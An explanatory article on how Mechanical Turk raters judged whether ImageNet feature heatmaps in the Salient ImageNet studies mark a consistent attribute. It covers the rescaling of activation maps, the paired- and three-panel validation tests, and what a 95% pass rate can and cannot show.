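# Human agreement tests for interpretability heatmaps

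## What does a heatmap of a neural feature show?

In human agreement tests for heatmaps, people look at coloured overlays on photographs and judge whether the colour marks the same thing each time. The overlays come from image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "drake" or "seat belt". Such a network contains thousands of units that respond to visual patterns, which emerged in training without anyone choosing them. Researchers try to identify these patterns because a classifier can reach the right answer for a bad reason. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) cites a network that had learned to associate cows with green pasture and failed to recognise cows on a beach.

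A heatmap shows where in a picture one unit responded. Building a heatmap is the easiest way to see how much it leaves out.

### From a grid of numbers to a red patch

These classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, which pass small pattern detectors across the whole image, layer after layer. The last layer produces a stack of grids, one per unit. Each cell holds a number for how strongly the unit responds at that place. The network then averages each grid down to a single number, a step called global average pooling. A unit at this stage is a neural feature, and its averaged value for an image is its activation. ResNet-50, the 50-layer network that Singla and Feizi used, has 2,048 neural features.

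In the last step, the network computes a score for each class. It multiplies each feature's activation by that class's weight for the feature and adds up the products. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction.

Take a made-up unit with a 3×3 grid, on a photograph of a duck on a pond:

```
before pooling        rescaled to 0–1
0   1   2             0.00   0.17   0.33
1   4   6             0.17   0.67   1.00
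0   2   2             0.00   0.33   0.33
```

The nine numbers on the left add up to 18, so the activation is 18 ÷ 9 = 2. If the weight from this feature to "drake" is 0.3, the feature adds 0.6 to the drake score. If its weight to "canoe" is −0.1, it takes 0.2 off the canoe score.

To draw the neural activation map, researchers take the grid from before averaging and rescale it so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. In this example, that means dividing by 6. They then enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, colour it on a scale from blue (near 0) to red (near 1), and lay the colours over the photograph to make the heatmap. In the example, the heatmap would be red at the right-hand end of the middle row, with a yellowish patch beside it in the centre.

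The heatmap doesn't show how strongly the feature responded. If every number in the grid were ten times smaller, the activation would be 0.2 but the heatmap would be the same. This matters when raters compare images that activate the feature strongly with images that activate it weakly. The heatmap also doesn't show the feature's weight, so it looks the same whether the feature raises the drake score, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

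Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the technique that these maps adapt, and they kept the weights. Their class activation map multiplies each unit's grid by its weight for one class and adds the grids together:

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(x, y)

Here f_k(x, y) is the response of unit k at position (x, y), and w_k^c is the weight of unit k for class c. This map's values sum to the class score (up to a constant), so the map divides the score among the parts of the image. A neural activation map shows only a single f_k, so it locates one unit's response but doesn't show how much that unit contributes to the class score.

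The maps are also coarse. Zhou and colleagues worked with grids from 7×7 to 14×14 cells, and they suspected that a 7×7 grid made one of their networks locate objects poorly. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 7×7 grid has one number for each patch of 32×32 pixels. The smooth outline of a red blob comes from enlarging the grid to fit the photograph.

### What the strongest images leave open

A heatmap shows where a unit responded in a picture, but not what pattern it responded to. To identify the pattern, researchers usually search a large collection for the pictures that activate the unit most and look for what they have in common. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls showing such pictures to raters perhaps the most common way to evaluate a description of a unit. It points out that this method misses pictures that contain the named thing but barely activate the unit, because the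 score is the share of top pictures that contain the thing.

Pictures that strongly activate a unit often share several things. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the photographs alone don't show whether the unit responds to sky, water or ground. The red in the heatmaps lies on the ground, which settles the question. In another of the paper's examples, the heatmaps don't help much, because the red falls on a monkey's body in one picture, on its tail in the next and on its face in a third.

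For cases like the monkey, they use a feature attack, which changes a photograph's pixels step by step in the direction that raises the feature's activation, within a limit on the total change. This exaggerates whatever the feature responds to. In the monkey pictures, limbs and tails grew more prominent. Singla and Feizi, who ran the procedure for 25 steps, describe a similar case where the heatmap covers both a cougar and some wires, and the attack brings out the wires.

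Raters seem to rely on the heatmap much more than on the feature attack. Singla, Nushi and colleagues collected 5,971 answers about 1,200 visualisations through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. About 43% of the answers named the heatmap as the most useful view, 18% the feature attack and 32% both. In the reasons workers gave in Singla and Feizi's study, "highlighted", the study's word for heatmaps, appears more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", its word for attacks, appears 29 times. The instructions had told workers to turn to the attack only when the heatmap was unclear, which explains part of that gap. Neither kind of picture is much use for a signal with no location, and Singla and Feizi concede that their approach may miss cues such as gender or race.

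### Why the features come from a robust model

Feature attacks mostly fail on ordinary classifiers. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that they could easily raise a unit's activation in a standard network, but the resulting image tended to look meaningless, and often much like the starting image. The same weakness makes adversarial examples possible. These are images with changes too small to notice that make a network answer wrongly. Engstrom and colleagues could even alter one photograph, almost invisibly, until the network's activations for it nearly matched those for an unrelated photograph.

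Adversarial training addresses this weakness directly. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the training pictures. Adversarial training first finds, for each picture, the change of limited size that most increases the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed picture. The result is called a robust model. When Engstrom and colleagues adjusted an image to maximise a unit's activation in a robust model, the same recognisable thing appeared whether they started from a photograph or from random noise. Adding rules about what natural images look like can also produce better-looking pictures from a standard network, but it is then hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the rules. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a separate search for misleading features, also used a robust model, on the grounds that a non-robust one would produce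 only meaningless noise.

It is less clear how much robustness helps beyond making the pictures legible. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of the field, cautions that claims about robust models' alignment with human perception rest mostly on visualisations of their internal representations. Researchers also picked these models because people can read their features, so being able to read them tells us little about the features of ordinary networks.

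The choice also lets researchers use two networks. The robust one is the source model, which supplies the features and heatmaps. Adversarial training reduces accuracy somewhat, so most deployed classifiers are standard ones. Researchers can use the heatmaps to study the behaviour of any of these as the target model. When the target model differs from the source model, Singla, Nushi and colleagues treat the features as attributes of the data, which may not be part of what the target model computes internally.

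### Which features people get to see

Nobody can inspect 2,048 features for each class of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes and about 1,300 training images in each. Singla and Feizi therefore rank them. For class i they take all training images that the robust model assigns to i, average the activation of feature j over those images, and multiply the average by the weight from j to i:

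importance of j for i = (mean activation of j) × (weight from j to i)

A feature with a mean activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.1 gets an importance of 0.2. A feature with a mean activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.6 gets 0.3 and ranks higher, although it activates more weakly. Singla and Feizi keep the five most important features for each class.

These importances add up over all features to the average class score (again up to a constant), so the ranking comes from an exact breakdown of a score the source model computes. Because the breakdown covers only one class's score at a time, a feature that raised every class's score equally would rank high for every class and never change a prediction. The earlier method of Singla, Nushi and colleagues ranked features by how much they revealed about the model's mistakes. Singla and Feizi dropped that approach because a model can use the background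 to classify every picture correctly, which leaves no mistakes to learn from.

People sort the five features for each class into core and spurious. A core feature's visual attribute is part of the object that the class names, such as a drake's head. A spurious feature's attribute, such as water, only tends to appear with the object. Singla and Feizi first told workers that an attribute was spurious if it could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs. Singla and Feizi therefore changed the question to whether the attribute is part of the object.

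A feature is labeled core or spurious for a particular class, so the same feature can have different labels for different classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows a feature that probably responds to mountains. It is labeled spurious for the alpine ibex, marmot and ski classes, and core for the valley and volcano classes.

Five workers judged each class-feature pair. They saw the five images that most strongly activated the feature, among those the robust model had assigned to the class, with their heatmaps and feature attacks, next to a description of the class. Each worker said whether the attribute was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer was used. Singla and Feizi tested 1,160 pairs from 232 classes this way. Workers judged 160 of the pairs spurious, including all five features for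 "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

### From five images to thousands

Labels that held only for the five images workers saw would be of little use, so Singla and Feizi extend each one to the 65 images of the class that activate the feature most. Each image's neural activation map then serves as a mask showing where the core or spurious attribute lies, which gives a dataset of 52,521 images. The follow-up by Singla, Moayeri and Feizi extends the label to 260 images per pair and produces more than a million masks. People looked at a small fraction of these. The selection also differs slightly, because the five labelled images are ones that the robust model *predicted* to be in the class, while the larger set consists of images whose *true* label is the class.

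Singla, Moayeri and Feizi argue that the extension should work because a network learns to connect an attribute with a class only if many images of that class contain it, so there should be many more images like the first five. That seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that the next sixty images by activation contain the attribute, because a feature might respond most strongly to one thing and more weakly to another. Singla, Nushi and colleagues tried their visualisations on 14 machine-learning practitioners, each of whom inspected two groups of images and the features that best explained the model's errors in each group. Four of the 14 could not describe the features for one of their two groups and wanted more than five examples. Some of these features seemed to combine two things, such as sky and wires, and for others the practitioners could not see how an image's appearance related to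 its activation.

So someone has to check, and the paired-panel test, which 95% of the spurious features passed, is the check that Singla and Feizi devised.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Suppose the heatmaps for a "drake" feature all mark the water around the duck in red. By comparing the pictures, from the one that activates the feature most strongly to the one that activates it least in the set, people can judge whether the heatmaps consistently mark the same attribute.

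Neither consistent heatmaps nor agreement on the core label shows that an attribute has been named correctly. A feature named "water" might really respond to ripples or a certain blue. For one ruffed grouse feature, all five of Singla and Feizi's workers said the red area was part of the main object. When asked why, two mentioned feathers, one the wing, and one the bird, while the fifth said only that the red parts were inside the object.

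Whether the model relies on the water when it answers "drake" is a separate question. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) distinguishes explanations of what in an input activates a unit from explanations of how the unit's activation affects the model's output, and argues that explanations of the second kind need a different method of evaluation. The usual terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language systems. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not have needed the explanation.

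## How does the paired-panel test work, and what did it find?

In the paired-panel test, raters see groups of heatmaps for one feature, taken from different activation levels, and judge whether all the groups mark the same thing. Researchers at the University of Maryland ran it twice on ImageNet, first with 160 features and then with 5,000, and about 95% of the features passed each time. The second run is mostly not a replication of the first, because the 160 features were all spurious and most of the 5,000 were core features.

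### Where the features came from

Singla and Feizi took the 160 spurious features for the test from their labelling study, which covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Labelling all of them would have cost too much, so they chose classes on which networks do unusually well or badly, rather than a random sample. They grouped images by true label, and again by the class a network predicted, and kept the 50 most accurate and the 50 least accurate classes from each grouping. They did this with one standard and one robust ResNet-50, which produced four lists of 100 classes, with 232 different classes in total.

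The instructions told workers how to judge borderline cases. For example, a cougar's nose and the structure of a steel bridge count as parts of the main object. A tree branch isn't part of a bird, and legs aren't part of a maillot, a garment for dancers. The 160 spurious pairs fell in 93 of the classes. Each of the five importance ranks had at least 19 of them, with more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so Singla and Feizi suggest that a more thorough search would look past the fifth feature.

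Some of these labels rested on a narrow vote. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) describes a public website that shows the workers' answers for each pair. Its sample page is for a feature of the alpine ibex class. Two workers thought the red fell on the ibex, and one of them mentioned its leg and head. The other three said it fell on the background or a separate object, and two of those named the mountain. The feature is therefore labeled spurious by three votes to two. The paired-panel test doesn't check these labels, because raters who answer "same" agree that the panels match, whatever each of them thinks the panels show.

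### Two panels, 160 features

For each spurious feature, Singla and Feizi went through these steps:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images whose true label is the class, and keep the 65 (5%) that activate the feature most.
2. Put the five highest of the 65, with their heatmaps, in one panel. Put the five lowest of the 65, with theirs, in a second panel beside it.
3. Ask five workers whether the heatmaps in both panels focus on the same thing. They can answer "same", "different", "Section A is unclear" or "Section B is unclear". They also write a reason and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.
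4. Count the feature as validated if a majority of the five answer "same".

For a "drake" feature that responds to water, a worker might see five ducks on open water on the left, and five pictures where the bird fills more of the frame on the right. If the red still lies on the water, the answer is "same". The pictures on the right are weak only by comparison, since the 65th of 1,300 images still activates the feature more than about 95% of the class does. No worker sees the images ranked 6 to 60. The assumption is that if the two sets match, the images ranked between them do too.

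The panels contained photographs and heatmaps but no feature attacks, so raters had no other help when the red covered two things, as it did with the cougar and the wires.

It's also slightly unclear what the workers had to compare. According to the main text, they judged whether the focus was on the same visual attribute, but according to the appendix, they judged whether it was on the same object. If the red fell on the duck's head in one panel and on its tail in the other, the object would be the same but the attribute would differ. For background features such as water, which made up many of the 160 features, the two wordings mean nearly the same thing.

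For 152 of the 160 features, or 95%, most workers answered "same". The abstract of the *Salient ImageNet* paper describes the method as generalising "extremely well" to new images, and the introduction gives 95% as its generalisation accuracy. This is the share of features that passed, not the share of images with a correct heatmap, and each feature counts once whether three workers or all five said "same". For the other eight features, workers may have seen different attributes, found a panel unreadable, or split so that no answer had a majority. The paper doesn't break these down, although Singla and Feizi released the anonymised answers with the data.

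They tested none of the 1,000 core features, but the dataset they built, Salient ImageNet, has masks for both core and spurious features. It has 65 masks for each pair, or 75,400 in total, spread over 52,521 images because one image can be among the top 65 for several features. About 86% of the masks belong to core features, so most of the dataset rested on the assumption that core features would do as well in the test as the spurious ones. The later study suggests they do better. The dataset's definition also covers all 160 spurious features, apparently including the eight that failed.

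Singla and Feizi also suggest using the display to adjust the cut-off of 65. Anyone who wants more or fewer images can try several cut-offs, looking each time at the top five and the bottom five, until both sets focus on the attribute. This may be the more practical use for someone building a dataset, since one person can do it in a few glances. But the person who wants the masks then judges whether they are good enough, which the crowd study avoided.

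### Three panels, 5,000 features

In the follow-up paper, *Core Risk Minimization*, Singla and colleagues first extend the labels to the other 768 classes. Workers judged another 3,840 pairs, 3,372 as core and 468 as spurious. The spurious share, 12%, is close to the earlier study's 14%, so choosing classes with extreme accuracy doesn't seem to have distorted that share much. With the earlier labels added, the paper reports 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs. Adding the two sets gives 4,372 and 628, so two pairs seem to have changed from core to spurious when the sets were combined. Of the 1,000 classes, 357 have at least one spurious feature, and in 15 all five features are spurious.

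They then ran a larger validation study on all 5,000 pairs, including those from the first 232 classes. For each pair, they took the 260 images of the class that activate the feature most, which is 20% of the class instead of 5%. From these they picked the five with the lowest activation and ten at random from the other 255. They sorted the 15 by activation into three panels of five.

The earlier study compared the feature's five strongest images directly with weaker ones, but the random draw usually leaves those five out of the first panel. Ten images drawn at random from 255 are on average about 23 ranks apart, so the first panel typically runs from around rank 23 to rank 116 and the middle panel from around 140 to 233. The last panel is always 256 to 260. In about four cases out of five, none of the five strongest images appears. Workers had based the core or spurious label on those images,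 or nearly the same ones, since the labelling study selected images by predicted class. The three-panel study is better at testing whether the attribute stays the same across a wide range of activations, but its link to the labelled images is weaker.

For every heatmap, the workers said whether the highlighted attribute looked different from the one in at least three other heatmaps in its panel. Then they said whether the three panels focused on the same attribute or different attributes, or whether a panel was unclear. As before, they gave reasons and rated their confidence.

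The per-heatmap question is an improvement. Suppose that three heatmaps in a panel mark water and two mark the duck. A careful worker flags each duck heatmap because it differs from three others, but doesn't flag the water heatmaps, which each differ from only two. In any panel that mixes two attributes, a careful worker would flag the minority in the same way. The two-panel form had no such question, and a worker who saw the same mixture of water and ducks on both sides could reasonably have answered "same".

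With five workers per pair, the study collected 25,000 sets of answers, and 375,000 judgements of single heatmaps if everyone completed the form. The results were:

- all pairs: 4,763 of 5,000 validated (95.26%)
- core features: 4,216 of 4,370 (96.48%)
- spurious features: 547 of 630 (86.83%)

The paper gives two rules for what counts as validated. According to the main text, a majority of workers had to answer "same" to both questions. According to the appendix, at least four of the five had to answer "same" about the panels, and at least four had to avoid answering "different" about the 15 heatmaps. Wang and colleagues, who report the same study with the same totals, give only the four-of-five rule. This only slightly favors the stricter rule, because their account repeats the earlier appendix almost word for word and all three of the earlier paper's authors also worked on theirs.

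Even the stricter rule can be read in two ways. It probably means that no single heatmap may have more than one objector, but it could also mean that four workers must have objected to none of the 15. If five workers each objected to a different heatmap, the feature would pass under the first reading and fail under the second. Unfortunately, the papers don't make clear which rule applies, and a rate of 95.26% is more impressive under the second reading than under a simple majority.

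### Why 95% and 86.83% are not like for like

The figure for spurious features was 95% in the first study and 86.83% in the second. The drop may mean that spurious features hold up less well over 260 images than over 65, but almost everything else about the test also changed between the studies.

| | Salient ImageNet | Salient ImageNet-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious features tested | 160 | 630 |
| Classes they come from | 93 | 357 |
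| Images each verdict covers | top 65 | top 260 |
| Images shown | 10, in two panels | 15, in three panels |
| Ranks shown | 1–5 and 61–65 | ten random from 1–255, and 256–260 |
| Question about single heatmaps | no | yes |
| Votes needed | majority of five | majority (main text) or four of five (appendix) |
| Spurious features validated | 95% | 86.83% |

Most of these changes make the test harder to pass. Three panels have to match instead of two, one odd heatmap can count against a feature, and the number of votes required may have risen from three to four. A feature that behaved the same in both studies could pass the first and fail the second. At least one change may make the test easier, because without the strongest images the first panel looks more like the others. The published totals don't show how much of the eight-point fall comes from going deeper into the ranking.

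The features also differ. The first 160 came from classes with unusually high or low accuracy, and the 630 come from the whole of ImageNet. The larger study tested the earlier pairs again, but the papers report only the combined figure. A separate result for those pairs should allow a cleaner comparison, because the features would be the same and only the procedure and depth would differ.

The similarity between 95% and 95.26% is also misleading. Core features make up 87% of the pairs in the larger study, so they largely determine its overall rate, but the first study didn't test any core features.

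A fairer comparison is between core and spurious features within the larger study, where both went through the same procedure. Spurious features make up about one in eight of the pairs but account for 83 of the 237 failures, more than a third. Because of this, Singla and colleagues stopped relying on masks from spurious features in their tests of model behaviour and instead treated everything outside the core mask as spurious.

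They don't examine why spurious features do worse, and the totals fit two explanations. One likely reason is that some of the pictures lack the spurious attribute. Nearly every photograph of a drake shows a bird, but not every one shows water. Far enough down the ranking for a water feature, there will be pictures without water, and the red patch will mark whatever activates the feature most, however weakly. If this happens before rank 260, the last panel will look different. Backgrounds may also be harder to recognise from a blurry patch of colour than heads or wheels are, in which case some of the failures are due to the raters and not the features.

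### Who the raters were

All the raters came from Mechanical Turk. Almost all the published details about them concern the labelling studies and could easily be misattributed to the validation studies.

For their labelling study, Singla and Feizi accepted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks on the platform with an approval rate of at least 95%. They rejected short or generic reasons and promised a bonus for detailed ones. Workers earned $0.10 per task, or about $8 an hour on average, which means they took about 45 seconds to study both panels, choose an answer and write the reason.

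Workers in the later labelling study, which covered the other 768 classes, received the same pay. Singla and colleagues report that 137 workers completed about 140 tasks each, which matches five answers for each of 3,840 pairs. At 45 seconds a task, that is about an hour and three quarters of work per person. Singla and Feizi had earlier reported an average of 5.66 tasks for each of 205 workers, or 1,160 tasks in total. But 1,160 is the number of pairs, and with five answers per pair the average should be about 28. They probably divided the number of pairs, rather than the number of answers, by the number of workers.

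Neither paper reports the pay, the number of workers or the time per task for its validation study. Singla and Feizi's screening rules refer to "our tasks", so they may have applied to both of their studies, and it would be odd to screen workers for only one. The three-panel form took more work than the labelling form because workers had to judge each of 15 heatmaps before the main question. How carefully they filled it in depends a good deal on the unreported pay.

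It would also help to know how many different people took part. A pool of 137 can supply five different workers for every pair, but if a few very active workers did most of the tasks, their habits would affect the results for thousands of features. A worker who tended to answer "same" whenever the red patches looked roughly alike would raise the validation rate across all the features they judged.

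### What the verdicts were used for

The main product of the larger study was masks. For each of the 4,216 core pairs that passed, Singla and colleagues accept the neural activation maps of all 260 images as valid masks:

4,216 × 260 = 1,096,160

This total is the "1M" in the dataset's name, Salient ImageNet-1M. It counts only core masks, and the 547 spurious pairs that passed would add another 142,220. The raters looked at 15 of the 260 images for each pair, or about 6%. Each passing verdict therefore also covers 245 images that nobody looked at in that study.

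For most of the 260, this seems reasonable. The ten random images are a fair sample of the range from 1 to 255, and if a feature's maps often highlighted something else, at least one such map would probably have appeared in the panels. But a fault in one image out of fifty would usually go unnoticed. The raters also judged what the red was *on*, not how well it covered it. Both papers acknowledge that the masks can miss part of the attribute. In the follow-up, Singla and colleagues enlarge the core masks before testing models with them, because the raw masks often leave out some of the object.

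The dataset's test set has 226,946 images, the top 65 for each pair, and its training set has the remaining 1,054,221 of ImageNet's training images. Only 565,950 of all these images have at least one validated core mask, so more than half have none. Singla and colleagues say that masks from outside the top 260 may be of lower quality, and that users can choose to keep only the images above a given rank. When they trained their own models, however, they used the maps of all core features for every image, regardless of activation, accepting noisier masks to get a much larger training set.

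Wang and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same verdicts. They were less interested in the outlines than in the order of the images. If a feature marks the same attribute from rank 1 to rank 260, they argue, then sorting by activation is a good way to collect images that contain the attribute. So Wang and colleagues give every image a "spuriosity" score:

spuriosity of x for class c = average, over the spurious features of c, of (activation for x − class mean) ÷ class standard deviation

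An otter photographed in rippling water gets a high score, and an otter on dry land gets a low one. The researchers then compare how accurately models classify the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images.

The panel test supports the top of this ranking well, but it gives less support for the bottom, where the method needs the attribute to be *absent*. The raters never saw images from the lower 80% of a class, and "same" at rank 260 means that the attribute was still there. Wang and colleagues warn that core masks may not be reliable for those images. They compute rankings for all 357 classes that have a spurious feature, and give no indication that they first removed the 83 features that failed.

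### Later uses

New runs of the paired-panel test are hard to find. Singla and Feizi recommended running the test on every new dataset as the last step of their method, but later researchers have mostly reused the ImageNet results.

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove small patches from an image one at a time and record which removals lower the model's confidence. They take the distinction between core and non-core features from Singla and Feizi. Their main measure uses bounding boxes to locate the object, and they use the Salient ImageNet masks, which they call human-annotated, as an additional check. That description is generous, because people labelled the features and approved a sample of the maps, but a neural network drew every mask. A reader who takes it literally will trust the outlines more than the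 panel test warrants.

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, were more careful about the outlines. They study how to divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of an image when some parts help only in certain contexts. They used the class-feature pairs to find candidate regions, such as the fire in a stove or the American flag on a flagpole, and outlined them with the object detector Grounding DINO and the segmentation model SAM. They then filtered the regions by how each one affected the model's score, which left 354 for a ResNet-50 and 108 for a vision transformer. This approach needs the spurious label to be roughly right but relies much less on the heatmap.

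Later papers also use the panel layout, but with a different question. *Spuriosity Rankings* has figures that contrast the highest-activating images of a class with the lowest-activating ones. The lowest-activating images appear in the lower row and are supposed to lack the attribute. Similarly, one prompt in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) presents high-activating and low-activating images and asks what property distinguishes them. Another presents images with red overlays and asks what property the overlays consistently highlight. Whoever answers has to name the property, while the workers in the Maryland studies could choose whether to name it in their written reasons. But the overlay prompt offers no way to reply that the overlays highlight several different things, which was the answer that could make a feature fail in the paired-panel test.

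## What does a verdict of "same attribute" establish?

A verdict of "same" is a judgement about ten or fifteen heatmaps, but researchers use it to support a claim about 65 or 260. Singla and Feizi are open about this. They want to know whether the heatmaps focus on one visual attribute "for all images in the subset", and once most workers have answered "same", they write that "we assume" it. Spelled out, the inference has three lines:

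1. Most raters answered "same" for these panels.
2. So the heatmaps in the panels mark one attribute.
3. So all the heatmaps in the set mark that attribute.

Line 2 follows from line 1 only if the raters would have noticed a difference, and line 3 follows from line 2 only if the panels represent the rest of the set. It helps to identify the set before taking either step.

### How low "lowest" goes

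The images in the "lowest" panel are the lowest only among the top 5% of a class in one study and the top 20% in the other, so neither panel shows a typical photograph of a drake. Wang and colleagues find that the spurious attribute is usually missing from the images that actually rank lowest in the class, so the red patch has to lie on something else.

Users of the data can easily miss this limit. According to its website, Salient Imagenet has five masks per image, one for each annotated feature of the class, and the description there gives no tested range. With about 1.28 million images, there are 6.4 million masks. The verdicts cover at most 5,000 × 260 = 1.3 million of them, so about four in five masks are untested.

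The cut-off is also a rank within one class, and the same rank can correspond to quite different activations in different classes. Feature 961 is spurious for the missile, projectile, sandbar and catamaran classes, perhaps because it responds to sky. If nearly every sandbar photograph has a wide sky and only some missile photographs do, the image at rank 260 activates the feature strongly for sandbars but weakly for missiles, so a pass for sandbars doesn't show that the feature would pass for missiles.

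### Panels from one class look alike anyway

Suppose someone replaced every heatmap for a "drake" feature with a red blob at the bottom centre of the picture, without using the network. Many photographs of ducks on ponds have water there, so a careful rater would answer "same". The answer would be correct, because the red lies on water each time, but nobody could learn from it what the feature responds to.

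The example shows how much of a match can come from the photographs alone, although real heatmaps do depend on the network. Both panels show the same kind of object, usually in the same kind of place. If the red is centered on the duck's breast in one panel and on the water just below it in the other, the coarse patches will cover some of both, and the panels will look much the same.

Singla and Feizi make a similar objection to an earlier method by Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), who asked workers what several images had in common without highlighting any region. Singla and Feizi point out that images can share several attributes even when they come from different classes. Ten images from one class will usually share more. The heatmap is supposed to narrow the choice, and it does when the red covers only one thing.

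A match between panels from different classes would be harder to explain away. If raters said that a missile panel and a sandbar panel for feature 961 marked the same attribute, the reason would probably not be a resemblance between the two classes. Many features would allow this comparison, since Wang and colleagues find that 63.8% of the spurious features are also core for some other class.

### What rescaling hides

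Researchers rescale each neural activation map separately, which hides how strongly the feature responded. Here are three made-up images, each with a grid of only three cells, where the third cell lies on water:

| Image | Responses | After rescaling | Activation (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response to water | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 0.25, 1 | 1.67 |
| Weak response to water | 0, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.25, 1 | 0.17 |
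| Almost no preference | 0.36, 0.37, 0.40 | 0, 0.25, 1 | 0.38 |

All three images get the same heatmap. Responses of 4 and 0.4 look equally red, so raters can't see that the feature responds more weakly in one image than in another. The last row is worse, because the feature responds almost equally to everything in the picture, yet the heatmap still shows a clear red patch on the water. That image also ranks above the second one, because the ranking uses the average over the grid, and a weak response everywhere can average more than a stronger response in one place.

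No later step restores the lost information. Singla and Feizi's code adds the colours to the photograph and then divides the result by its largest value, so the overall brightness doesn't reveal the activation either.

Rescaling does help this test in one way. Every map has a red patch somewhere, so a picture without water will show red on something else, and the rater can object to it. On a colour scale shared by all the images, the weak maps would be almost entirely blue, and raters would probably call the panel unclear. How much rescaling matters depends on how far activation falls between the first and last panels. The panels don't show this drop, which surely varies between features.

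### Same object or same attribute?

Like the first paper, the paper on the larger study uses "attribute" in the main text but "object" in the appendix. The difference matters most for core features. Workers had already judged that a core feature's attribute was part of the main object, so if the label is right, the answer to "Is it the same object?" is almost automatically yes, wherever on the bird the heatmap is red.

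People also choose different levels of detail without prompting. In Singla and Feizi's labelling study, five workers explained their answers about a "barn spider" feature. Four named the legs, and the fifth wrote only that the focus was on the spider. If the heatmaps moved from the legs to the body, the first four might well answer "different" and the fifth "same", and all five would be describing what they saw accurately.

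Whether the coarser reading does harm depends on what the verdict is used for. To test models, Singla and colleagues take each core feature for which an image is in the class's top 65, and merge those features' maps of the image into one mask, using the highest value at each pixel. This only requires the red to stay on the bird. But claiming that the feature detects heads, or that it responds to only one thing, requires the finer reading. The larger study's question about single heatmaps may help here, because both accounts of it use the word "attribute". But to answer it, workers only compare heatmaps within a panel, so they would have nothing to flag if a feature marked heads throughout the first panel and tails throughout the last.

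### What a 95% validation rate is compatible with

The validation rate depends on how many features are consistent and on how often raters pass a feature that isn't. Let c be the share of features that are consistent, and f the chance that an inconsistent feature gets a verdict of "same" anyway. If raters always pass consistent features, then

validation rate = c + (1 − c) × f

If 95% of the features are consistent and raters never pass an inconsistent one, the rate is 95%. If only 75% are consistent and raters pass 80% of the others, the rate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8, which is also 95%. Other combinations work too:

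| Inconsistent features that raters pass (f) | Features that are really consistent (c) | Inconsistent features among those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% |
| 80% | 75% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% | 47% |

Most features would still be consistent if f is moderate. Even if raters passed half of the inconsistent features (f = 0.5), 90% of all features would be consistent. That share falls quickly as f rises further.

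It would be absurd for 80% of inconsistent features to pass if inconsistency always meant water in one panel and a duck's head in the other, but it's less absurd if the red has moved from one part of the duck to another and the question is about the object. Each worker's error rate can also be lower than 80%. If each worker wrongly answers "same" two times out of three, independently of the others, a majority of five will pass the feature 79% of the time.

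If the rule required four of the five, the same workers would pass it only 46% of the time. The papers give both rules for the larger study, so the ambiguity matters. For the question about the panels alone, a validation rate of 95.26% with those workers would mean that about 77% of the features are consistent under the majority rule and about 91% under the stricter one.

Workers probably don't make their mistakes independently, because the same misleading panels may mislead all five in the same way. Using five workers instead of one protects well against a careless individual, but much less against an impression they all share, such as "the red is on the bird".

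Raters can also make the opposite error and fail a consistent feature, perhaps because the water is blue in one panel and brown in the other. The true share of consistent features could then be higher than 95%. It could even be 100%, with raters wrongly failing one feature in twenty.

### Why control pairs would help

To estimate f, researchers need to show raters some panels that ought to fail. They could put five heatmaps from one feature beside five from another, mix these control pairs in with the real ones without telling the raters, and count how often the verdict is "same". If the raters judged 5% of the control pairs "same", the reported 95% would mean roughly what it seems to mean, but if they judged 80% "same", it would be much weaker evidence about the features.

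Neither study reports any control pairs, and Wang and colleagues mention none when they describe the larger study again. As published, the procedure always shows workers panels from a single feature. If "same" seems right nearly every time, a worker who does dozens of these tasks may start to expect it and look less carefully.

Both panels in a control pair should come from the same class. If one panel showed ducks and the other keyboards, raters would get nearly all such pairs right without showing that they can spot a subtler change. The drake class has three core and two spurious features among its top five, so a control pair could place a panel for a core feature next to one for a spurious feature.

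Features 925 and 341, the two spurious drake features, would make a bad control pair. Feature 925 is also spurious for the black swan, American coot and hippopotamus classes, and feature 341 is also spurious for the beaver and the red-breasted merganser, a diving duck. Both probably respond to water or something close to it. If so, "same" would be the correct answer even though the features are different.

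Even good control pairs can be used to estimate f only for differences about as large as the ones they contain. Pairs of a core feature and a spurious one can be used to measure how often raters miss a change from the duck to its surroundings, but measuring how often they miss a smaller change, such as from ripples to reeds, would need harder pairs.

Adding control pairs would have been a small change. The larger study had more than 300 classes with both a core and a spurious feature. Workers earned ten cents per answer for labelling, and at that rate 100 control pairs with five workers each would cost $50. That would be enough to estimate f to within about ten percentage points.

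### What ten random heatmaps can miss

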